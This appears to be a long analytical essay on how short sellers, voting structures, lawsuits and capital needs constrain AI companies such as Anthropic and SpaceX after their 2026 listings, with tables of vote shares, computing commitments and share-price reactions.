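CoreWeave lost $33 billion of market value in six weeks in late 2025. Whelan, in the Wall Street Journal, attributed this partly to construction delays at a Texas data centre and Chanos's criticism. But in August 2026 the shares jumped 19 percent in a day after the company reported that quarterly revenue had more than doubled to $2.58 billion. Its losses had also doubled, and it had used almost $6 billion more cash than it generated (Axios' *Understanding the surge in CoreWeave's stock* (2026)). The demand is consistent with CoreWeave's claim that its chips hold their value, but the cash shortfall also fits Chanos's worry that the business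 can't yet pay for its own growth.

Companies publish in a footnote how long they assume their chips will last, and anyone can recalculate the profits using a different lifespan. Burry and Chanos gave ordinary investors a reason to look at this public information.

### How often short sellers are right

When a share price falls after a short seller's report and stays down, that suggests other investors checked the claims and believed them. If the price soon recovers, the report looks more like a false alarm or manipulation. Researchers have found both patterns.

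*How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (Alexander Ljungqvist and Wenlan Qian, 2016) examines more than a hundred campaigns by small short sellers. The sellers were too small to push prices down by their own trading, and their targets were often hard to short, but they succeeded by giving existing shareholders convincing reasons to sell. Shares to borrow have been scarce at Anthropic, but a short seller with a tiny position could still move the price if its evidence was good.

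In *Short and Distort* (2020), Joshua Mitts studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on companies published between 2010 and 2017. Share prices typically fell and then recovered sharply, and he found signs that the authors had traded options to profit from the dip. An author who loses credibility under one pseudonym can start again under another.

*Distorting the Shorts* (Block, 2022) disputes this. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, argues that Mitts's own data show that investors largely judged the articles correct, and that the writers' trading did not cause the falls. Block makes his living from short reports, so he is not neutral, but readers can check his argument against the data. The two academic papers conflict less than Block's dispute suggests, because a firm that publishes under its own name has a reputation to lose. All the campaigns against AI companies described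 here came from named firms, though C3 AI's quick recovery shows that a name does not guarantee accuracy.

Company replies aren't much of a guide to whether short sellers' claims are accurate. In *Responding to Activist Short Sellers* (2021), Janja Brendel and James Ryans found that only a minority of targets replied publicly.

### The conviction of Andrew Left

Short sellers now face more legal risk. On 1 June 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted Andrew Left of Citron Research on 13 counts of securities fraud and acquitted him on four. Prosecutors said he made public statements to move a share price, then quickly closed his position without telling his followers (The Irish Times' *Short seller Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud* (2026)). Estimates of his profit range from $16 million to $21 million.

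One of the trades was a bet that Nvidia's shares would rise. According to prosecutors, Left first suggested to a portfolio manager that they put together a case against the company. He then announced that Citron was buying the shares and expected them to rise from $143 to $165, but sold at around $150 and made at least $960,000 (International Business Times UK's *Who Is Andrew Left?*). Prosecutors also said he tipped off hedge funds about coming reports in return for a cut of their profits, and hid the payments with fake invoices.

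Left argued that he believed what he published and had no duty to hold a position for any set time. After the verdict he wrote that nobody had accused him of lying, according to The Standard's *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud*. But his lawyers say in their request for a new trial that a single witness did accuse him of outright false statements, and that they learned too late of an insider-trading investigation involving that witness. The court scheduled arguments for 1 December and sentencing for 8 December. He faces up to 25 years in prison.

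In this case, other short sellers are most worried by the prosecutors' argument about Left's disclaimer. He had warned readers that he might trade at any time, and prosecutors argued that he should have said he *would*, because he already planned to. According to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*, Muddy Waters now warns that it intends to start buying back most of its position, "possibly all", as soon as it publishes. Kerrisdale tells readers to assume the same. Some investors who fund short sellers are waiting for the appeal before deciding whether to continue.

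Clearer warnings seem a small burden for short sellers who want to stay in business, and they help readers. But Left is not the only short seller to face legal scrutiny. In 2023 the Justice Department was investigating nearly 30 short-selling firms, including Kerrisdale, according to Accounting Today's *C3.ai plunges after short-seller alleges accounting issues*. A small firm with good evidence against a very rich company may decide that publishing isn't worth the legal risk, particularly if it expects any fall in the share price to be brief.

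### Why safety failings escape them

Short sellers can only partly enforce disclosure. At iLearningEngines and Super Micro, they raised problems that auditors or officials later took seriously. But they can't compel a company to publish anything, and they rely on regulators and journalists to follow up on what they find. In November 2026, Burry pointed out that Nvidia had changed its reporting of sales by country a year earlier, which made it harder to see where its chips end up. He wrote this after the Wall Street Journal investigated how Nvidia chips reached Chinese companies through Southeast Asia.

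No short seller appears to have exposed a safety failing in a frontier lab's models. Short sellers are good at checking whether customers exist, revenue is real and goods reached their documented destinations. Safety evidence is harder to get. Labs keep the most informative results, such as tests on unreleased models, private, and a short seller who trades on results an employee leaked could face an insider-trading case. Anyone can test a released model, but researchers already publish ways around safeguards for free, and one more example would probably not move the share price.

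A short seller has tested a product's safety before. In October 2024 Hindenburg set up accounts on the games platform Roblox, some posing as children, and reported that it had easily found sexual content and signs of grooming. Roblox rejected the report, and its shares closed only slightly lower. Several American states later sued the company over child safety. Hindenburg had identified a serious problem, but investors showed little concern until it threatened to cost the company money.

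Short sellers have the least incentive to expose the most serious risks. Suppose a lab has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would cut its share price by 80 percent. Betting on that accident has an expected gain of 0.8 percent a year, so a 1 percent annual borrowing fee would turn it into a loss. The short seller would also lose money in every year that the shares rose, and it might not survive a catastrophic accident to collect its profit.

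A short seller would do better to target a lab's lies about safety than the danger itself. If a listed lab told investors that it ran certain tests before every release, and former employees could show that it had skipped them, a short seller would have the same kind of case that Wolfpack tried to make against Innodata. The share price might fall quickly if customers or regulators reacted, which would do the most harm to a lab that still needed to raise money. The founder's votes would not protect the lab from this. But a short seller could not make this case against a lab that had promised nothing specific about safety.

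## What voting control leaves to outside shareholders at Anthropic and SpaceX

Insiders at Anthropic and SpaceX can outvote all hedge funds, pension funds and campaign groups combined. Those groups depend on votes to influence a company, but short sellers can hurt one without voting.

### Anthropic's two special shares

Public investors in Anthropic own Class A shares, with one vote each. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes four other classes, including two whose holders decide who runs the company. Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders, holds the only Class F share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share. Neither share entitles its holder to any of Anthropic's profits.

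The Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, which include shareholder proposals and the election of any directors the trust doesn't choose. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus, the share's number of votes rises whenever Anthropic issues more Class A shares, so new shareholders can't dilute it. The founders' 50.1 percent doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic they own, whereas Zuckerberg would lose control of Meta if he sold enough of his shares.

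Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and on most matters a majority decides. Any four of the seven can therefore direct the 50.1 percent, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If neither side has a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. This can happen only if a founder abstains or leaves, because seven yes-or-no votes always produce a majority. Suppose three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 60 percent of the Class A votes are in favour. Founder LLC then also casts 60 percent of its votes in favour, and the proposal passes.

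Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's largest backers, receive Class N shares, which have no general vote. If they sell those shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and the buyer can vote them.

The trust's share has no vote on general matters either, but it elects four of the seven directors. Its hold on the fourth is weaker than on the other three. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust nominates this director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove them. The founders will probably control that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on it but exempts companies with a controlling holder, and Anthropic is using the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*

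The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. It would have to choose directors who were willing to do it. The founders, for their part, can help to dissolve the trust. All seven would have to agree, and a majority of shareholders with voting rights would have to approve, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026)

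The founders' share has no expiry date, but it can lapse. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes the share back after a further 450 days, without paying for it. Outside shareholders would then decide general votes, but the trust would still choose most of the board. Directors would also start serving three-year terms in three groups, so shareholders could replace only some of them each year.

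### The most an opposed proposal can win

If Founder LLC votes against a proposal, it can get at most 49.9 percent of the vote, even if every Class A share supports it. The founders also own many of those shares. Financial Express reports that each founder's own holding carries 1.6 percent of the total vote after the IPO.

- Class F share: 50.1 percent
- Founders' own Class A shares: 7 × 1.6 = 11.2 percent
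- Everyone else: 100 − 50.1 − 11.2 = 38.7 percent

A proposal that all seven founders oppose can therefore win at most about 39 percent of the vote. Founders may vote their own shares as they like, so three who disagreed with Founder LLC's decision to oppose a proposal could still vote for it, which would raise the maximum to 43.5 percent.

Low turnout among outside shareholders would reduce their share of the vote. If the founders' share keeps its full weight regardless of turnout, and holders of only four fifths of the outside shares vote, unanimous outside support comes to 31.0 ÷ (50.1 + 11.2 + 31.0), or 33.6 percent.

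The training-data proposals won roughly a third of the outside votes at Meta and Alphabet. With full turnout, the same support at Anthropic would produce an official result of about 13 percent. That would meet the 5 percent threshold for filing again after a first vote, but not the 15 percent threshold after a second.

### When a buyer at the listing can file

Rule 14a-8 requires new shareholders to wait before they can submit a proposal, and the annual filing deadline can lengthen that wait. The table assumes that Anthropic publishes its proxy statement in late April each year, which would put the deadline in late December.

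| Bought at $83 a share | Shares needed | Earliest filing | First meeting with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 302 | November 2027 | 2028 |
| $15,000 | 181 | November 2028 | 2029 |
| $2,000 | 25 | November 2029 | 2030 |

If Anthropic instead publishes its 2027 statement before about 19 March, the first of these investors will qualify after the deadline for the 2028 meeting and will have to wait until 2029. The SEC may have rescinded the rule by then.

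### Musk's majority and the Texas conditions

According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the company's Class B shares, which have ten votes each, elect a majority of the directors by themselves, and both share classes vote together on the rest. Musk controls the board because he holds most of the votes in each case, while outside shareholders have no vote on most of the directors. If Musk sold enough shares to lose his overall majority, he would still choose most of the board as long as he held most of the Class B votes.

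Published figures for Musk's share of the vote differ. The preliminary prospectus gives 82.3 percent, which leaves 17.7 percent for everyone else. National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026) gives 85.1 percent, which leaves 14.9 percent. If the second figure is right, a proposal that every outside shareholder supported would still miss the 15 percent it needs on its second vote to be eligible for resubmission.

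SpaceX has also adopted the optional Texas conditions for shareholder proposals, which let a filer qualify with either 3 percent of the company or $1 million in shares. The company was worth $1.77 trillion when it set its IPO price, according to Mondaq's *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer*, so a 3 percent stake would have cost $53.1 billion. The $1 million threshold would have required 7,408 shares at the IPO price of $135.

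The other main Texas condition requires a filer to solicit the holders of at least 67 percent of the voting power. All the shareholders except Musk have less than 18 percent between them, so nobody can meet the condition without soliciting him. A literal reading would let a filer solicit only Musk, since he has more than 67 percent on his own. A court might reject that reading, but a filer with little money has a good reason to try it.

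### Suing SpaceX

A shareholder who can't win a vote may still go to court. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually because its directors won't sue themselves or one another. SpaceX's bylaws allow such suits only by holders of at least 3 percent of the shares. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* puts that stake at roughly $37 billion, using an earlier valuation of $1.25 trillion. Norway's oil fund holds 0.05 percent of SpaceX, one-sixtieth of the required stake.

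The bylaw prevents suits like the one that a man with nine Tesla shares brought over Musk's 2018 pay package. A Delaware judge found that Musk had controlled the board's process and ordered Tesla to cancel the package. The state's supreme court reversed that order in December 2025 and awarded the plaintiff one dollar, so Musk kept the package, but only after years of public evidence and argument. In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Musk a billion restricted shares, which he will receive in full only if the company reaches set market values and a million people live on Mars, and a holder of nine SpaceX shares can't bring a derivative suit over that grant.

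Shareholders can also sue for their own losses, for instance if they bought shares because of a false statement. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* reports that SpaceX requires most of these claims to go to the Texas Business Court. If that court rules that it has no jurisdiction, the claim goes to binding arbitration in Houston.

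A claim that the IPO prospectus was misleading would normally stay in the Texas court, because federal law lets state courts hear such claims. Only federal courts may hear claims of fraud in later share trading, so those would go to arbitration. In September 2025 the SEC dropped its objection to IPOs by companies with mandatory shareholder arbitration, which it would previously have held up. SpaceX was the first major company to take advantage of the change.

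In both places, shareholders must bring their claims individually rather than as a class, although SpaceX may combine them. Suppose a false statement costs each of 10,000 investors $4,500. Their combined claim of $45 million would easily cover lawyers and expert witnesses, but an investor acting alone would probably spend more than $4,500 to recover the loss.

SpaceX's rules on shareholder claims may not survive a legal challenge. The Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld bans on class claims in arbitration, but SpaceX's ban on class actions in court can't rely on the same federal arbitration law. Lawyers quoted in *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) said that investors will certainly challenge the system, and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations if many investors filed at once.

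### Suing Anthropic over its mission

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations* notes that shareholders can sue if they think the directors are balancing these badly.

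Delaware's statute limits these suits at a listed company to holders of at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the IPO price, a holder of 24,097 Anthropic shares would meet the $2 million threshold. SpaceX requires a stake worth more than $52 billion for a derivative suit.

A shareholder lawsuit accusing Anthropic's directors of neglecting its public purpose would be hard to win. Directors generally satisfy the law if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and don't choose something that no sensible person would approve. Directors who released a model after a cursory safety review might fail that test, but those who reached the wrong answer after a serious review would probably pass. Shareholders may also lack evidence, since a Delaware public benefit corporation has to report to them on its mission only every other year. Someone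 injured by a model may have other legal claims, but only shareholders can bring this one.

Investors have also sued over founder control itself. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that the founders of Cloudflare, an internet services company, face a lawsuit in Delaware for trying to strengthen their control seven years after listing. Anthropic created its founders' share just before the IPO and described it in the prospectus, so its new shareholders will find it much harder to claim that anyone took votes from them.

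| Channel | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Board contest | Founders decide three seats and the trust fills the other four; a rival candidate needs four founders or a deadlock among them | Musk decides every seat |
| Shareholder proposal | At most about 39% if all founders oppose it | At most about 18% if Musk opposes it; $1 million stake under Texas law |
| Votes against directors | Can embarrass three directors but not remove them; no vote on the trust's choices | Can embarrass a minority of the board; no vote on the Class B directors |
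| Lawsuit | $2 million stake to enforce the public purpose; judges give directors wide latitude | 3% stake, about $53 billion at the IPO value, for a derivative suit; other claims one at a time |

The first three channels are most useful for giving managers information. The founders and trustees would learn from a 35 percent vote at Anthropic that nearly every outside investor disagreed with them.

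### Investors' objections before the listings

Investors have more bargaining power before an IPO than afterwards, because they can refuse to buy. CII wrote to SpaceX on 9 June 2026, two days before the company set its price. It has supported one vote per share since it adopted its first policy in 1985, and it also took issue with the arbitration bylaw, the move to Texas and the Class B shares' right to elect most of the board. SOC Investment Group addressed the buyers instead, warning them about SpaceX's valuation, transparency and governance, according to Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*

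SpaceX went public with Musk's control and the arbitration bylaw intact. It raised $75 billion, and its shares rose 19 percent on the first day. By 23 June they had fallen more than 20 percent from their peak, which National Law Review attributes partly to a backlash over governance. The shares had climbed 67 percent in three trading sessions before the fall, so some of it can be explained without the backlash.

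New York City comptroller Mark Levine, whose office oversees the city's pension fund investments, objected to Anthropic's structure around the time of its IPO. He saw some merit in a public benefit corporation, since its directors may put safety ahead of growth, but complained that the founders' control "gives no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism." Anthropic didn't respond to a request for comment and kept the arrangement. It sold $81.3 billion of shares in the IPO and another $26 billion privately.

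Refusing to buy shares works only if enough investors do it. Both companies had more than enough willing buyers, and index funds must buy any shares that enter their index.

### The case for insulation

Anthropic argues in its prospectus that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests in the short, medium or long term. A lab that expects to delay a profitable model for extra tests has an obvious reason to want shareholders who can't punish it for the delay.

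In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, they had a duty to shareholders to accept his offer because it was so far above what their advisers said the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh other interests against the price, so Anthropic's board could lawfully refuse a buyer who offered twice the company's market value but had no interest in safety.

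That is a good argument for the public benefit corporation and the trust, but a weaker one for the founders' 50.1 percent. Legal 500 compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found that the first had no founders' share. The trust already chose most of the board in that draft, so a hedge fund could not have taken over the company by winning the remaining seats. The founders' share mainly secures their influence over those seats and lets them defeat proposals. It also provides some protection if the trustees choose badly or lose interest in the mission.

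### What the critics fear

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School worries that in a dispute over whether to hold back a model, the founders and employees could, as he told NPR, "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights." The employees have a lot to lose from a delay, since NPR puts the combined equity of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 staff at an estimated $232 billion. But the founders would have to be unanimous, so a single founder who sided with the trust could prevent this.

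The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Trustees who know a lot about running institutions might choose sound directors and still miss a technical warning. Jill Fisch doubts that anyone can settle what the mission requires, because people disagree so much about what socially responsible AI is.

Insulated managers can also miss shareholders' warnings. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Shareholders had raised the subject at its annual meetings for years, but Zuckerberg's votes allowed Meta to dismiss their proposals. Outside shareholders bore most of the cost, though nobody can show that adopting the proposals would have prevented the harm or the payment.

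SpaceX's structure is harder to defend on safety grounds because it has no body like Anthropic's trust, and Musk answers to no other founder. Anthropic's outside shareholders can't remove the trustees, but they can write to them. A trustee with no financial stake may listen to a pension fund's argument about safety more readily than to a hedge fund's argument about margins.

### Hong Kong and OpenAI

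Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of general-purpose models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu gives each share one vote. MiniMax's founders hold shares with extra votes, but the exchange's rules limit those shares to one vote each on certain questions, including appointing and removing independent directors. Outside shareholders there can help choose the directors meant to oversee the founders, which they can't do at Anthropic or, for most of the board, at SpaceX.

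OpenAI, which may list in 2027, also runs its business as a public benefit corporation, and a non-profit foundation appoints its directors. If OpenAI keeps that arrangement, public shareholders will have no more power over its board than they have at Anthropic.

OpenAI's board had the formal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but employees and investors with no vote on the board helped reverse its decision. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

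## How share price and the need for capital act without a vote

Anthropic's outside shareholders can't remove its founders, but they can sell their shares. If enough of them do, the price falls, each new share raises less money and employees' shares lose value. Critics can also cite a low price, as Altimeter did in 2022 after Meta's shares had fallen more than 60 percent.

### Selling as a threat

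Admati and Pfleiderer (2009), in *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism*, model a large shareholder who knows more than the market about what a manager is doing. If that shareholder sells, the price falls, so a manager who owns shares has a reason to behave well before anyone sells. Suppose the manager would personally gain *b* from a decision that shareholders dislike, owns a fraction *w* of the company, and expects the sale to cut the company's value by *D*. The threat works if:

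*wD* > *b*

A manager who owns 2 percent of the company would lose $1 billion if its value fell by $50 billion. That loss should deter someone who wants a grander headquarters, but it might not deter a founder who thinks that delaying a model will prevent a disaster.

The power to sell can also encourage patience. In *Blockholder Trading, Market Efficiency, and Managerial Myopia*, Edmans (2009) argues that large shareholders who study a company closely will keep their shares through a bad quarter if profits fell because of a good investment. The share price then falls less, and managers have less reason to cut the investment. This could protect safety testing too, but only if large shareholders can tell whether a delay is due to careful testing or a failing model.

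*Exit as Governance* (Bharath, Jayaraman and Nagar, 2013) tested the theory. A threat to sell is weaker when shares are hard to trade, so the study looked at financial crises, which made trading harder, and at the American switch to decimal share prices, which made it easier. Companies with large shareholders lost more value in the crises and gained more after the switch, especially if their managers' wealth depended on the share price. This is good evidence about the average company, but it may not apply to the few whose founder has a guaranteed majority.

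At Anthropic, the shareholders that fit the model most closely are Amazon and Google. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts their stakes at 14.6 and 13.4 percent. As suppliers they know the business well, but they also compete with Anthropic, so other investors might not know how to interpret a sale. Index funds, which can't threaten to sell, could buy up to 30 percent of the offered shares by the end of 2026, according to an estimate in *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026).

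### A third more shares for the same money

If a company's share price falls by a fraction *d*, it has to issue 1 ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many new shares to raise the same sum. The table applies this to a hypothetical company with 10 billion shares that wants to raise $100 billion.

| Share price | New shares needed | Part of the company that existing owners keep |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 billion | 90.9% |
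| $75 | 1.33 billion | 88.2% |
| $50 | 2 billion | 83.3% |

After a 25 percent fall in its share price, the company has to issue a third more shares to raise the same amount. Existing owners give up another 2.7 percent of the company, which is unwelcome but manageable unless the company raises capital repeatedly.

Anthropic faced a fall of this size before it listed. Some investors cut their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. The listing and the private sale alongside it eventually raised $119.5 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*. That sum is about 6 percent of the higher valuation and 8 percent of the lower one.

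A low share price reduces the wealth of Anthropic's founders but not their control, because new shares can't dilute their vote. Zuckerberg has slightly less protection. If Meta issued 150 million new Class A shares, its Class B shares' portion of the total vote would fall from 60.9 to 59.3 percent.

### How soon Anthropic will need more

Anthropic has spent little of the money it has raised. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026. Zinner puts its net proceeds from the listing and private sale at about $117 billion, which would bring its cash and short-term investments to roughly $249 billion.

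Changes in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments accounted for $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026, so the size of the loss does not show that the company is running out of money. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that the notes become more valuable as Anthropic does, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss, which means a falling valuation would have made the loss smaller.

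Anthropic's operating loss for the nine months was only $1.26 billion, and the research firm Sacra reports that operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. In the third quarter the company had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. It attributed the loss to computing power rented at short notice, which it said costs much more than capacity under its long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

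Anthropic may need to raise money from the market again because of those long contracts. It has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. According to The Standard, about $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The payments average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If Anthropic had no revenue and no other expenses, $249 billion would cover the payments until about spring 2029.

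Anthropic has revenue, so it can probably ignore a low share price for a year or two. A long slump or a stall in sales would be harder to withstand. thezvi notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so borrowing isn't a cheap alternative to selling shares.

One loan could make a fall in Anthropic's share price more damaging. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to the chip supplier Broadcom to cover lease payments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The interest rate is normally 9 percent. If Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and the notes may convert into shares at 85 percent of the market price.

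If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, the higher rate would add $1.68 billion a year. At a market price of $100, the $42 billion in notes would convert into 420 million shares at full price and 494 million at the discount. A delayed model could cause the missed revenue, which could in turn lower the share price. If the price fell to $75, the discounted notes would convert into 659 million shares, 57 percent more than the 420 million at $100 without the discount.

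### What Anthropic could put off if it delayed a model

Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to compete, as quoted in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Its customers can also leave quickly. Many have no long-term contract, and five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*.

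Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. We can make a crude version of that model from published figures. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a delay cost it an increase of that size, the loss would be about 2 percent of its $249 billion.

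Most of the computing bill would stay the same. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80 percent of the commitments in the September draft either could not be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use. The amounts below come from that report and later filings, except the SpaceX total, which comes from UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

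| Computing cost | Amount | If Anthropic delayed a model |
|---|---|---|
| Google cloud | $121.3 billion | Fixed; Anthropic pays for any shortfall in use |
| Amazon cloud | $110 billion | Fixed on similar terms |
| Microsoft cloud | $31.4 billion | Fixed unless Microsoft breaches the contract |
| Broadcom equipment leases | $161.2 billion | Largely fixed |
| SpaceX computing | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | Anthropic can end much of it from 2027 with 90 days' notice |
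| Short-term computing | $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic can let it lapse |

Anthropic could also slow its hiring and postpone new contracts. If it cancelled the SpaceX deal, SpaceX would lose a big customer, so caution at one listed lab could lower the share price of another.

The fixed contracts make extra safety work cheaper, even though they make a delay look wasteful. Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool and can move them between tasks. If it has to pay for the chips anyway, using them for another month of tests adds little to the bill, and the main cost is the revenue that the new model would have earned. The Indian Express reports that safety work got 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development in a sample week in July.

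### Employees' shares

Anthropic's share price would probably affect its employees more than its cash reserves. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* counts 1.77 billion shares under options, which staff can buy for an average of $2.91 each, and another 1.03 billion in stock awards. At the record close of $121.04 on 3 December, the options and awards were together worth about $334 billion after the cost of exercising the options. A 25 percent fall in the share price would cut that by $85 billion, an average of $16 million for each of 5,300 employees, though individual holdings vary and former employees hold some of the shares.

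Long-serving employees could bear a fall in the share price, because an option to buy at $2.91 is still valuable after the price has fallen 90 percent. Recent recruits have more to lose, because they received their awards when the price was already high. After a 25 percent fall, Anthropic would have to promise a new researcher a third more shares to offer the same value.

Share-based pay cost Anthropic $1.2 billion in 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, and the company has yet to record another $26.8 billion of this expense, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Companies generally fix the expense using the share's value when they grant the award, so a later fall in the price hurts employees without reducing the cost that Anthropic reports.

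Employees will feel the pressure most around the time they can sell their shares. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that eligible holders could sell up to 10 percent of their shares from the first day of trading and another 35 percent after the company publishes its 2026 results. Announcing a delay just before they can sell would cost them a lot of money and severely test their belief in the mission.

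### Alphabet and Meta pay more of their own way

Alphabet's operations generated about $165 billion of cash in 2025, and it spent $91 billion on capital expenditure. Meta's generated $116 billion, and it spent $72 billion. A company in this position can build data centres for years without raising money from investors.

That independence is shrinking. Alphabet's first spending plan for 2026 exceeded the cash its operations brought in during 2025, as does Meta's latest plan. Both companies' cash flow should grow in 2026, but Meta is also looking for outside money. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Meta aims to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

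This changes how a low share price affects Meta. In 2022 the company was buying back its own shares, so each dollar bought more of them as the price fell. A company that sells new shares raises less from each one when the price is low. Zuckerberg's votes are almost as secure as in 2022, but he now has a stronger reason to care what investors think.

### Have investors punished spending or slowness?

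Investors have reacted very differently to Meta's and Alphabet's spending plans. The last column shows the change in the share price on the next trading day.

| Announcement | Planned capital expenditure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 4 February 2025 | About $75 billion for 2025 | −7.3% |
| Alphabet, 23 July 2025 | Raised to about $85 billion | +1.0% |
| Meta, 30 July 2025 | $66–72 billion for 2025 | +11.3% |
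| Meta, 29 October 2025 | $70–72 billion, with much larger growth in 2026 | −11.3% |
| Alphabet, 29 October 2025 | Raised to $91–93 billion | +2.5% |
| Meta, 28 January 2026 | $115–135 billion for 2026 | +10.4% |
| Alphabet, 4 February 2026 | $175–185 billion for 2026 | −0.5% |

Shares rose by just under 1 percent on average. Meta's jumped and Alphabet's hardly moved in response to the two companies' enormous spending plans for 2026, which suggests that investors don't simply dislike spending.

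Sales explain the pattern better. In February 2025 Alphabet reported slower cloud growth than investors had hoped for. In January 2026 Meta forecast a sharp rise in both revenue and spending. Microsoft reported record capital expenditure and slightly slower cloud growth the same evening, and its shares fell 10 percent. Investors seem willing to pay for data centres as long as sales keep accelerating. But the companies published all these plans with their quarterly results, so nobody can separate the reaction to the spending from the reaction to everything else, and seven announcements are a very small sample.

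Anthropic's short record also suggests that moving slowly is dangerous. Its revenue grew 144 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then 47 percent from the second to the third, according to Sacra. thezvi attributes the slowdown to a period when customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI released an impressive one. Investors cut their valuation of Anthropic by one-fourth in the same period, though they were also losing patience with AI spending in general.

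On 3 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was almost 20 percent short of its revenue target after its latest model got a lukewarm reception. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) describes an overnight fall of 3.2 percent in Anthropic's shares and nearly 5 percent in Nvidia's. Investors apparently took the news as bad for the whole industry, although a rival's weak release might have helped Anthropic.

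### Price reactions to pauses and safety incidents

A few listed developers have paused or delayed AI products, or had embarrassing failures.

| Event | Change in share price | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement, February 2023 | −7.7% on 8 February | Microsoft had just shown its own AI search engine |
| Google stopped its Gemini model from making images of people, 22 February 2024 | About +1% that day, −4.4% on 26 February | Criticism of the images had spread over the weekend |
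| Microsoft delayed Recall, which saves pictures of a user's screen, over security worries, 13 June 2024 | +0.2% the next day | Recall was a small part of its business |
| Apple delayed an improved Siri assistant, 7 March 2025 | −4.8% the next trading day | The Nasdaq index fell 4.0% |
| The press reported that Meta had delayed its Behemoth model, 15 May 2025 | −2.4% that day | The reported problem was weak performance |

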